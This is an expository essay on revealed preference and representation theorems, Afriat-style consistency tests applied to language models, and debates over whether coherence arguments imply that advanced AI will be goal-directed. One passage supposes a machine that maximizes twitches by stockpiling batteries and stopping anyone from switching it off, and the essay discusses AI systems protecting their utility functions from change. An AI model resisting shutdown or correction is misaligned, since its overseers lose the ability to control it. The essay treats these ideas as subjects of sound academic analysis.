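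Sen concludes that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. We could restore consistency by treating "the last apple" as a separate outcome, like the gift after a fair toss, but to do that we would need to know that the guest cares about manners. Bhattacharyya and colleagues build a general framework for such redescriptions and agree that Sen's point still holds.

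### What the preference relation stands for

The guest has not violated any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Those axioms concern a relation between pairs of lotteries, and menus don't appear in them. They imply Chernoff's condition only if we also assume that the relation ranks the same options the same way whatever else is on offer, and that the person always chooses the option she ranks highest.

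Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from a ranking, but some other theorems start from choices. In 1966 Marcel Richter proved that a person's choices from a collection of menus fit a single complete and transitive ranking if and only if they satisfy the congruence axiom. Under this axiom, if she chooses x when y is available, or a chain of such choices leads from x to y, she never chooses y and rejects x from a menu that contains both. The guest violates the axiom, so no such ranking of the red apple, the green apple and going without fits her choices.

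Dekel and Lipman connect preference and choice by stipulation, interpreting a preference relation as a record of observed choices from pairs only. This is a legitimate way to use Savage's theorem, but the theorem does not establish the interpretation. Its proof would be equally valid if the relation stood for which acts are better for the person, as in Greaves's reading of Harsanyi.

Looking only at choices between two options doesn't avoid Sen's problem either. If the guest can only take the red apple or go without, the red apple is the last one, so she declines it, and she does the same with the green apple. An economist who recorded these two choices would conclude that she would rather go without than have either apple, and would wrongly predict that she takes nothing from a bowl that contains both.

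If "she prefers A to B" means that she has actually chosen A over B, then almost everyone violates completeness, because nobody has faced a choice between every pair of lotteries. Even when someone has made a choice, we may learn little from it about her ranking. Sen points out that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. We then can't tell from their choice whether they prefer what they took, are indifferent, or have no settled ranking of the two.

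We could instead take the statement to mean that she would choose A if she had to choose between A and B. This reading covers many more pairs, but offering someone a choice can change what she believes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who cares about peace in Syria and about being able to play the piano. If someone really offered her a choice between peace in Syria and a lottery that would give her one or the other, she could infer from the offer alone that she was going to get at least one of them. Her choice would then depend on beliefs she doesn't have now, so it might not match her present ranking.

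On a third reading, the guest prefers A to B if she ranks A higher, all things considered, given her present beliefs and desires. This ranking is a state of mind that helps to cause her choices. She ranks having an apple politely above going without, and going without above being rude, even when there is no fruit around. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that Ramsey and von Neumann showed, at best, how to derive utilities from preferences of this kind. We would still have to find out what her ranking is, and her choices are only part of the evidence for it.

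### Samuelson's purchases and Savage's decisions

The practice of equating preference with choice owes much to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to base the theory of consumer demand on what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she then not buy the second basket when she can afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the requirement to chains of purchases. Economists who accepted the ordinalists' doubts about satisfaction could now study demand without making claims about satisfaction.

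Savage used similar language. He explained preference between two acts by what a person would decide if she had to choose one of them. He wanted such decisions, rather than answers to introspective questions, to settle what she prefers, at least in principle. Preferences in his sense are therefore dispositions to choose, although some of the choices could never arise, such as choosing an act that gives a son the gift after a fair toss whichever way the coin lands.

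But Savage's argument for his axioms doesn't fit this language well. He asked readers how they would react if they noticed they were violating the axioms, and he thought he had corrected an error when he changed his own answer to the Allais problem. If his preferences had been nothing more than his choices, he would just have had one set of preferences before and another afterwards. To call the change a correction, he needed some standard that his first choice had failed to meet. That standard could be his considered values or a reason he had overlooked.

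### Romeo and the poison

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the guest's case from an older one, which Luce and Raiffa published in 1957. A customer orders fish from a menu that lists only steak and fish. When the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are available, the customer switches to steak. He wants steak only if the restaurant is good enough to cook it well, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails. In an example from Sen, a woman accepts a man's invitation to coffee, but when he says that she could also smoke marijuana with him, she declines both and goes home.

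The guest applies a rule of politeness that we can't state without mentioning what else is in the bowl. The customer cares about the quality of the steak, which is the same whatever the menu lists, and the longer menu changes only what he believes about that quality. An observer who doesn't know his beliefs will think that his preference between steak and fish has reversed, though his desire for good food has stayed the same.

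The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. For example, Romeo finds Juliet in her tomb and drinks poison because he believes she is dead. She is actually asleep, and he could have lived with her if he had waited. Given the options he really had, he chose death over life with Juliet, but he didn't prefer death.

Suppose that life with Juliet has a utility of 10 for him, death has 0 and life without her has −5. If p is his probability that she is alive, then staying alive has an expected utility of

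10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5.

He should therefore drink the poison if p is less than 1/3. Someone who knew that Juliet was only asleep, and who would rather die than live with her, would also drink it. We can tell the two men apart only if we know what they believe.

Savage's theorem derives beliefs from preferences instead of assuming them, but it doesn't solve this problem, because we still have to know which acts Romeo thinks he is choosing between. Suppose one act yields death whether or not Juliet is alive, and the other yields life with her if she is alive and life without her if she is dead. His preference for the first is then compatible with a strong desire to live with her. But if he had thought that the bottle contained wine, drinking from it wouldn't have shown that he preferred death to anything. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with someone who picks an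 apple over a banana because he thinks the banana is made of wax.

*Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) gives further reasons why we can't get from behavior to the preference relation that the theorems require. Even if we know all of a person's options, a choice from five shows at most that she ranks the one she takes at least as high as each of the other four, not how she ranks those four among themselves. We can't simply combine this choice with her choices at other times, since her beliefs may have changed.

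Elliott also distinguishes how Romeo would have behaved with different evidence, for instance if the friar's letter about the sleeping potion had reached him, from what he would have chosen from a different set of options. The philosopher David Lewis thought that a person's evidence and behavior, actual and hypothetical, constrain what we may say she believes and desires. His theory uses facts about how she would behave with different evidence, whereas applying Savage's theorem requires facts about what she would choose from different options. Elliott concludes that Savage's uniqueness result does not conflict with Lewis's view that very different beliefs and desires can fit all of a person's evidence and behavior.

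### Should economists care about the mind?

Johanna Thoma grants the point about beliefs but thinks revealed preference theory can survive it. In her view, theorists must mention a person's beliefs when describing the options, but can still treat preferences over those options as patterns of choice. On this account, Romeo chose death over what he saw as the alternative, life without Juliet. The same concession would presumably allow an economist to describe the guest's option as taking the last apple. This is a reasonable defense of a research method, but it means giving up on inferring preferences from behavior alone.

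The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer separate economics from psychology more strictly, holding that economic models make predictions about choices and that evidence about what goes on in people's heads can't refute those models. Dekel and Lipman don't take the story behind a model literally either, but they think an implausible story may make us less confident in the model's predictions about new cases. They also think evidence other than choices can help us predict choices. For example, someone who learns from a conversation that the guest worries about manners can predict what she will do with the last pear, even if nobody has seen her make that choice before.

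Ken Binmore, another defender of revealed preference, repeats Luce and Raiffa's warning against explaining a choice by its higher utility. The warning is correct if utility only summarizes choices, but whether a mental ranking also explains them is a separate question.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that there is more to preference than choice. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists can't observe directly but treat as real because their best theories refer to them. People's choices are evidence of their preferences, and it is a mistake to equate something with the evidence for it. Dietrich and List think economists already refer to mental states in their own explanations, such as that a person bought insurance because she feared a loss. They don't conclude that economists must study brains instead of minds.

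The better reading depends on what we want to use a theorem for. If we only want to predict fruit sales, we lose little by treating preferences as choices. If we want to explain why the guest left the apple, or to criticize her for it, we need to know what she cares about. But if we read the axioms as norms for a mental ranking, we can't conclude anything about behavior unless we also assume that people choose the option they rank highest among those they believe they have. People who act from habit or weakness of will don't always do so.

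### Testing a finite list of purchases

An observer has only a finite list of choices, which is far less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or Savage's requires. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a representation theorem for a finite list of purchases where we know the prices and what the shopper bought.

Suppose that apples cost $1 and pears cost $2 one week, and the prices are swapped the next. A shopper who spends $12 each week buys 2 apples and 5 pears in the first week and 5 apples and 2 pears in the second. The second basket would have cost her only $9 in the first week, so by buying the first basket she revealed a preference for it. But the first basket would also have cost only $9 in the second week, when she rejected it. If she always likes having more fruit, no utility function can explain both purchases.

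The general condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Suppose that a chain of purchases leads from basket x to basket y, with each basket in the chain affordable when the shopper bought the one before it. GARP requires that x cost at least as much as y when she bought y. Afriat showed that a list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave, increasing utility function gives each purchase the highest utility she could afford at the time. Andrews (2026) emphasizes in *Revealed Rationality* that the test therefore covers everything that utility maximization implies for those purchases. If the shopper passes, no further test of the same data can show that she wasn't maximizing some utility function.

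Even if the shopper passes the test, we can't tell which function she maximizes. Suppose she had instead bought 6 apples and 3 pears in the first week and 3 apples and 6 pears in the second. She would have passed, and her purchases would fit a utility equal to the number of apples times the number of pears. They would also fit a utility equal to the smaller of two sums, apples plus twice the pears and pears plus twice the apples. But under the first function she would prefer 4 of each fruit to 14 apples and no pears, and under the second she would prefer the 14 apples.

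Passing also doesn't show that she maximizes expected utility, since Afriat's theorem involves no probabilities. Suppose an investor can buy tickets that pay $10 if it rains and tickets that pay $10 if it is sunny. When rain tickets cost $2 and sun tickets cost $1, she spends $12 on 5 rain tickets and 2 sun tickets. Later the prices are swapped, and she spends $120 on 20 rain tickets and 50 sun tickets. Her choices satisfy GARP because she couldn't have afforded the later purchase on the earlier occasion.

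But if an extra dollar never adds more utility to a larger sum than to a smaller one, buying more of the pricier rain tickets makes sense only if she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as sunshine. Her later purchase makes sense only if she thinks sunshine is at least twice as likely as rain, and no single probability fits both purchases. Andrews describes a stronger condition, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015, that rules out such combinations. Choices of this kind satisfy this condition if and only if they fit expected utility with one probability function and one concave utility function for money.

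Both tests take actual choices as evidence and assume that the person's ranking stays the same from one occasion to the next. A person may therefore fail a test because their ranking changed, not because it was inconsistent. The investor may have heard a new forecast, and the shopper may have had guests in the first week who liked pears. As with the last apple, we have to look beyond the purchases to find out whether something like this happened.

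### Preferences of language models

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models, whose answers to large numbers of choice problems are easy to collect. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, budgets to spend in problems about risk, time, sharing with others and food. They measured its consistency with an index that Afriat proposed in 1973. Under this index, a basket counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a certain fraction of what the shopper spent, and the score is the highest fraction at which violations of GARP disappear. The shopper with the inconsistent baskets scores 0.75, since $9 is 75% of $12, while a shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1. GPT-3.5's average scores were above 0.997 in all four areas and higher than those of human subjects in similar experiments. But each problem involved only two goods and the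 model faced relatively few budgets, which makes inconsistency harder to detect.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) makes more ambitious claims. It fits utilities to language models' stated choices between described outcomes. It finds that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that some of the goals implied by the fitted utilities are unappealing. It treats the utilities as a value system that emerges as models grow, and proposes to measure and control that system.

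Describing the utilities as values goes beyond treating preference as a record of answers. It requires at least a stable disposition to choose, and perhaps something inside the model that functions as a mental ranking. A good fit to stated choices doesn't establish either. One would also need evidence that the choices stay the same when irrelevant details of the question change, and that the model acts on them when it can bring about one of the outcomes.

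However, according to Andrews, later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence, so it is still disputed how strongly coherent values emerge. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though models that reasoned more before answering violated them less. Yamin and colleagues (2026) asked models for both probabilities and decisions, and found that the stated probabilities didn't fully explain the decisions. Romeo's problem therefore arises here too, because we can't safely assume that a model's choices depend on the beliefs it reports.

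Andrews's own, more modest proposal, in a draft of August 2026, is to generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers and measure how far they are from satisfying the conditions of a representation theorem. The test for budgets would come from Afriat's theorem, the test for bets from Echenique and Saito's theorem, and the test for stated probabilities from a theorem of de Finetti's. Developers could use the scores to evaluate models or as penalties in training, and nobody would have to label any answer right or wrong. Andrews stresses that a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

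This proposal treats preference as a pattern in a model's answers and assumes nothing about mental states. It still requires judgments that can't be based on the answers alone. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role within each set of problems, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. But he would count it as a violation if a model answered the same formal problem differently when the wording changed. That is sensible when the new wording doesn't change anything that matters to the choice. However, a description that mentions other people at the table may give a model, like the guest, a good reason to leave the apple, and the theorems can't determine which changes of wording matter in this way.

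## A robot that only twitches: utility functions over whole histories

Some writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system will have goals, and will want power and resources to achieve them. They start from coherence arguments, which are meant to show that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy when another one is never worse and sometimes better. They argue that a very intelligent system would avoid such mistakes, so it would maximize expected utility and therefore have goals. The step from maximizing expected utility to having goals is a mistake, even if the coherence arguments succeed.

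In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah argues against this step with the example of a robot that constantly twitches. He shows that the robot maximizes expected utility, as does anything else, however it behaves.

Let a history be a complete record of what happens to the robot and what it does, and let its policy be the rule that determines its next action from the history so far. We assign a utility of 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. The proof takes two lines:

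- Whatever else happens, the robot acts as its policy prescribes, so its expected utility is 1.
- No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy has a higher expected utility.

The proof doesn't depend on the robot twitching, so it also works for Shah's other examples, a system that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A" and one that follows a list of randomly drawn actions, one for each possible history. We could also have proved the result by giving every history the same utility, which makes every policy optimal. But Shah's kind of function makes the robot's policy better than any policy that might lead it to act differently.

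### Twitching and trying to twitch

Shah's own function gives the robot 1 for each step at which it acts as its policy prescribes. This works if the number of steps is fixed. Suppose instead that the battery lasts three steps, or ten if the robot spends the second step recharging. Twitching until the battery is empty scores 3, but recharging once and twitching at every other step scores 9, so the robot that only twitches doesn't maximize its total. The all-or-nothing function avoids this problem because a single wrong action reduces the whole history's utility to 0.

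A machine that maximized its number of twitches would recharge, and it would have a reason to stockpile batteries and to stop anyone from switching it off. That machine would have a goal in the ordinary sense. Shah's robot could be a motor connected to a random number generator, which will twitch until the power runs out and do nothing to prevent this. Both machines maximize the expected value of some utility function, so we can't tell from that description which one will resist being switched off.

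Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behavior as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Shah uses an intuitive notion of goal-directedness without defining it. The twitching robot is not goal-directed in either sense. All behavior maximizes some utility function, including behavior that isn't goal-directed, so we can't infer that an agent has goals from the existence of such a function.

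We also can't predict what the robot will do from the fact that such a utility function exists. Suppose we have watched the robot twitch a thousand times. One function assigns 1 only to histories in which it twitches again, and another assigns 1 only to histories in which it stops. Both fit everything we have seen, so we can't choose between them unless we already know what the robot will do next.

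Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals, possibly simplicity. "It tries to win" describes a chess program briefly, and this description helps us predict the program's moves in positions we have never seen. The twitching robot's utility function contains its whole policy, so we gain nothing by using the function instead of the policy. Shah expects a system that calculates with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. However, the theorems don't imply that a system works this way.

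The same gap affects other arguments about AI. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems will protect their utility functions from change, but Shah points out that Omohundro began by defining an AI as a system that has goals. Another common argument is that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. This may be true if the function is wrong about something people care about deeply. But Shah observes that if a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and its only error is to give 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, maximizing it wouldn't lead to a catastrophe.

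Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many different outcomes without using this knowledge to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine. But then the argument that advanced AI will have goals depends on what people are likely to build, because intelligence alone doesn't imply having goals.

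### Why the theorem still has content

Even if every behavior maximizes some utility function, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still excludes some rankings of lotteries. The theorem is about a ranking of all lotteries, while a single course of behavior shows at most which of the available options ranked highest.

Suppose the robot acts only twice, and can twitch (T) or rest (R) each time. There are four possible histories, TT, TR, RT and RR, and the robot produces TT. To apply the theorem, we would need a ranking of every lottery over the four, including whether TR for certain is better than an even chance of TT or RR. If the utilities of TT, TR, RT and RR are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the even chance is better, by 0.5 to 0. If they are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, TR is better, by 0.9 to 0.5. TT has the highest utility in both cases, so the robot's twitching is not evidence for either ranking.

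Some rankings of lotteries can't be represented by the expected value of any utility function. Suppose someone puts TT first and TR above RT, but prefers an even chance of RT or RR to an even chance of TR or RR. This ranking violates independence, even though its objects are whole histories. If she can choose any of the four histories, she will still choose TT, as the robot does. So "maximizes expected utility" can mean that a complete ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms, or only that someone's actual behavior is optimal for some utility function. Shah's construction shows only that everyone meets the second condition.

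Shah also considers whether his construction leaves the theorem empty. He notes that the construction involves no probabilities, while most of the axioms are about lotteries. If each policy leads to exactly one history, he says, the axioms require only transitive preferences between outcomes, and we can meet that requirement by ranking the history that occurs above the rest. He thinks the theorem is useful to someone who already has probabilistic beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes, but not very interesting if the outcomes are whole histories. Offering the robot actual lotteries wouldn't help much, because each choice would become part of the history. The same difficulty arises when every prize is labeled with the lottery it came from.

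### Leaving the journey out of the outcome

Utility theory can rule out more behavior if we decide in advance that only certain facts count as part of an outcome. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. She will waste a lot of money on taxis, riding in circles. If an outcome is the city she is in, no utility function fits her preferences. But if an outcome is her whole journey, we can assign a utility of 1 to riding in circles and 0 to everything else.

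We could also count only the money she has at the end, and assume that more is better. If she starts in San Francisco with $100 and takes three $20 rides that bring her back there, she ends with $40, although she could have stayed and kept $100. No utility function that increases with money makes taking the rides optimal. If she enjoys taxi rides, we were wrong to count only the money.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a general result for the case where only a system's state at a fixed final time has value. At each earlier time, the system takes an action that may depend on the time and its current state. The current state and the action completely determine the next state, so there is no uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell show that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value.

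Suppose our robot is in a house with a kitchen, a hall and a study. It has one move left and can go to any room or stay where it is, but it only twitches, so it stays. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there even though it could have moved to the hall, so its policy is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall. If it starts in the hall, it stays there too, so the hall must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The two rooms must therefore have equal value, and the same reasoning applies to the study. Wentworth and Lorell give staying put as an example of a policy that fits only uniform values.

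If we saw the robot only in the kitchen, we could say that it values ending up there. To rule this out, we need to know what it would do from the other rooms.

A policy can choose inconsistently between some rooms and still be optimal for values that are not all equal. Suppose the robot stays in the kitchen if it starts there, and otherwise ends in the study. It sometimes chooses the kitchen over the study and sometimes the reverse, so its policy can be optimal only if the two rooms have equal value. But it never ends in the hall, so values of 1, 1 and 0 for the kitchen, study and hall make its policy optimal.

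With three starting rooms and three possible destinations for each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies for the last move. Only the six that send the robot to three different rooms from the three starting points require uniform values. If we assume that one room is better than both others, only three policies can be optimal, namely always going to the kitchen, always to the hall, or always to the study. So the number of policies we can exclude depends heavily on whether we allow ties. With ten rooms and ties allowed, only about one in 2,800 policies requires uniform values.

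The proof for more than one move works backwards from the end. The value of a state at an earlier time is the highest final value the system can still reach from it. If a policy chooses state x over y on one occasion and y over x on another at the same time step, then x and y must have equal value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, they must all have the same value. Otherwise, Wentworth and Lorell group the final states that must have equal value. The policy's choices between groups never form a cycle, so they can number the groups in order and use the numbers as values.

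They expect the main lesson to hold more widely, and show that it also applies to approximately optimal policies. But their proof doesn't extend to a system that is uncertain about which state it is in, and unlike Savage's theorem, it doesn't derive probabilities. If we also allow values for earlier steps, any policy can be optimal again, since we can reward each of its actions enough to outweigh anything that comes later.

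Wentworth and Lorell think that people who make the common criticism that anything maximizes some utility function usually misunderstand what coherence is. In their view, the question is whether a system maximizes utility over something specific, especially something far in the future. They compare this to electric fields. Suitably placed charges can produce any field, but a field in a vacuum has to obey much stricter laws. They exempt Shah because he told them he knew the claim was misleading in isolation and had used it to make a different point.

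A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objects that we need a separate argument that a superintelligent system would maximize one of these restricted functions. Shah likewise sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will depend only on the state of the world at one time. He adds that such functions can't capture everything people care about. The mother with one gift, for example, cares whether a fair toss decided who got it, but the final state may show only which child has it.

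Fitting a restricted utility function doesn't show that something has goals either. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its behavior fits a utility function on final positions that is highest at the bottom. This function even helps us predict where the marble will go, but few people would say the marble is trying to get there.

### Pressure toward goals

In her reply to Shah, Grace grants that coherence is compatible with any behavior, but claims that coherence arguments may still discourage behavior they permit. Suppose a household robot has some tendency to tidy rooms, but it keeps moving books from the desk to the shelf, then to the floor, then back to the desk. If it can detect this loop and change its own program, its aim of tidying the room gives it a reason to remove the loop. After many such changes, it may be much better at tidying rooms, and so more goal-directed.

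AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that systems that are already slightly goal-directed face some pressure to become more so. This pressure doesn't affect the twitching robot, which has no aim that its twitching could frustrate. Grace's argument is therefore compatible with Shah's, since he denies only that intelligence implies goals without a further premise.

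Even for the household robot, it is uncertain how strong the pressure is. The robot could also become coherent by giving up its aim of a tidy room, or by coming to value carrying books around. To predict that it will get better at tidying, we need to assume that this aim is strong enough to survive the change.

Defenders of the original argument were still replying to Shah in 2026. One reply is that developers often train AI systems by rewarding the results of long tasks. A system that goes around in circles gets worse results, so training will tend to remove this behavior, even though some utility function over histories would make it optimal. This is a much better reason than the theorem to expect goal-directed AI, but it is an empirical claim about how people build AI systems. Shah explicitly set aside the question of whether people are likely to build systems with goals.

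Even if training makes a system useful, we still have to ask what it is aiming at. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to histories in which a trading program always does what a skilled trader who makes only legal trades would do, and 0 to all others. Unlike the twitching robot, a program that maximizes this function could make a lot of money, but it would refuse an illegal trade that a profit-maximizing program would make. Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that working out which goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than finding a formal model of how it makes decisions. Both trading programs maximize expected utility, so to tell which one we have, we would need to know what it does when an illegal trade is profitable.

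## An egg or a wedding album: incomplete preferences and the claim that violators lose

Shah's argument leaves open whether coherence arguments succeed. They rely on the claim that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility is open to certain avoidable losses. Many writers on AI have presented this claim as a mathematical result, but Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies that anyone has proved it. His main example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album.

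Suppose Clara can have either the egg or the album and prefers neither. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this, although she would rather have the egg and the dollar than the egg alone.

If Clara were indifferent between the egg and the album, adding a dollar to one would make her prefer it. For example, she is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, so if we add a bill to one pot or take one out, she will prefer the pot with more money. Her attitude to the egg and the album is instead a preferential gap, which means that neither is at least as preferred as the other. Completeness rules out such gaps, so Clara violates it.

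No utility function fits her preferences. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so they would need the same utility. She also has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, so those would need the same utility too. Then the egg would have the same utility with or without the dollar, but she prefers to have the dollar.

### Having to choose

People who equate preference with choice may think that everyone's preferences are complete, because Clara has to choose something. On this view, if she always takes the same item, she prefers it. If she tosses a coin or sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, she must be indifferent.

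Thornley replies that Clara can choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. Tossing a coin between the egg and the album is consistent with both indifference and a gap in her preferences. To tell which, we need to know how she treats other options. She might also toss a coin between the album and the egg with a dollar, but she would never toss one between the egg with a dollar and the egg alone.

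Even this test shows that Clara's preferences are incomplete only if we assume that her indifference is transitive. Someone who cares only about taste might be unable to tell coffee with one lump of sugar from coffee with two, or two lumps from three, but able to tell one from three. She may be indifferent in the first two comparisons and have a preference in the last. Her ranking is then complete, but her indifference is not transitive. Clara's answers would fit this description too, and she violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on either description. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly which conditions of rationality we need before such a test reveals incompleteness.

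### What the theorems say about losses

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey concern which preferences we can represent by expected utility. Thornley points out that none of them involves trades, exploiters or losses. The first theorem implies that no utility function represents Clara's preferences, but not that anything bad will happen to her. Showing that harm would follow requires a separate argument, with assumptions about how she makes a series of choices.

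Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from a lack of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and assumed that preferences without cycles must rank everything in a single order. Clara's preferences contain no cycle, since her only preference among the three options is for the egg with a dollar over the egg, but they don't determine where the album ranks.

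Writers still use the name "coherence theorem". Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "the classical coherence theorem". Levine states the theorem correctly, lists completeness among its assumptions and treats exploitation as a separate reason to expect agents to maximize utility. An agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle, so competition may favor agents without such preferences. This doesn't establish how competition would affect Clara, because her preferences contain no cycle.

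### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Two other results that people call coherence theorems do concern losses. Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If she will pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and $6 for one that pays $10 if it doesn't, a bookmaker can sell her both. She pays $12 and gets back $10, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. According to Dutch book arguments, which generalize this example, a bookmaker can arrange a certain loss for a person if and only if her degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. A similar argument supports conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence.

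These arguments assume that a person's degrees of belief determine the prices she will pay for bets, which was not true of Mr. Smith. They also assume that she will pay as much for two tickets together as for each separately. More importantly for Clara, they restrict only degrees of belief. Hers can obey the laws of probability perfectly, because her difficulty isn't about how likely anything is. (Cox's theorem, which often appears in the same lists, derives probabilities from axioms about degrees of belief and involves neither preferences nor losses.)

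The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is about policies for choosing an action based on what one observes. A policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Suppose a doctor has no observations to indicate whether an infection is bacterial or viral. Giving an antibiotic scores 10 if the infection is bacterial and 0 if it is viral, waiting scores 0 and 10, and a half dose scores 4 either way. Whatever the probability of a bacterial infection, either the antibiotic or waiting has an expected score of at least 5, so the half dose is never best. The half dose is also dominated, because a coin toss between the antibiotic and waiting has an expected score of 5 either way. If the half dose scored 6, it would be best at a probability of one half, and nothing would dominate it.

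In cases like this, with finitely many actions and circumstances, the theorem implies that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability function that gives every circumstance a positive probability. This theorem comes closest to what coherence arguments need, but it derives only the probabilities and takes the scores as given. Thornley notes that it therefore assumes complete and transitive preferences. If some of the results were eggs and others were albums, we would have no single set of scores for Clara, and the theorem wouldn't apply to her.

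### The dean's contracts and Clara's egg

The usual argument that someone who violates an axiom will lose is a money pump, a series of trades that her preferences allow and that leaves her with something worse than she could have kept. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a story set in 1955. A dean can offer a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because a little extra money doesn't make up for the loss of prestige. But he prefers assistant to full, because it pays a lot more. He pays $20 each time to swap full for assistant, assistant for associate and associate for full, and ends up where he started with $60 less.

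A candidate who knows about all three offers can avoid being exploited. He can predict that if he takes the associate professorship, he will then pay to get the full professorship back. He would rather keep the assistant professorship, so he stops after the first trade, with a contract he likes better than his original one.

Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean first offers to leave the candidate's full professorship alone for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap it for the associate professorship, and if he refuses again, for the assistant one. The candidate would accept the last offer, so at the second he would be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. At the first, he is therefore choosing between the associate professorship and the full one less $20. He prefers the full one even at that price,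 so he pays $20 to keep a contract he already had.

Clara has no cycle, so an exploiter needs a different scheme. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997. Let A be the egg, B the album and A− the egg less a dollar. Clara prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. She starts with the egg and knows that she faces up to two choices:

- Node 1: keep A, or swap it for B and go on to node 2.
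- Node 2: keep B, or swap it for A−.

At node 1, Clara doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may swap the egg for the album. At node 2, she doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so she may swap back. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

The dean's candidate has to pay, given his preferences and foresight, but Clara's preferences don't require her to swap twice. She could keep the egg at node 1 or the album at node 2 without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and notes that it is a poor way to make money, because the exploiter may end up with an egg in exchange for an album.

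### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes that Clara follow a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down the egg at node 1, so she keeps the album at node 2.

He argues that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades she will be offered, and she can predict her later choices and take them into account. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy conflicts with her preferences only if it rules out Y because she likes Y less than X, leaving her with Z, which she likes even less. By transitivity, she also likes Z less than X. She could have foreseen that both remaining options would be worse than X, so she would have taken X when it was available, and the conflict would not have arisen.

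The second assumption is strong. Suppose Clara swaps the egg for the album, a flood destroys the album, and her insurer offers her $5 or $10. She likes both less than the egg, so the policy rules them out. Thornley says that when people don't know what is coming, we can blame their losses on ignorance rather than their preferences. This is a fair answer to the charge that gaps are irrational, but anyone who used the policy would need to allow exceptions.

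The policy also depends only on past offers. Suppose node 2 offers the egg plus a dollar instead of the egg less a dollar. If Clara expects to keep the album at node 2, she may as well keep the egg at node 1. She then ends up with the egg alone when she could have had the egg and a dollar, but she hasn't violated the policy because she hadn't turned anything down before. Thornley uses the same case against Wentworth's earlier proposal to trade only for something one strictly prefers to what one has. Someone who follows that rule never trades the egg for the album, so she never gets the dollar.

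Clara can avoid both kinds of loss by comparing whole plans and rejecting any plan if another available plan leads to something she prefers. In this version, "swap twice" rules out "keep the egg", and in the original version "keep the egg" rules out "swap twice". This works only if she can carry out the plan she chooses.

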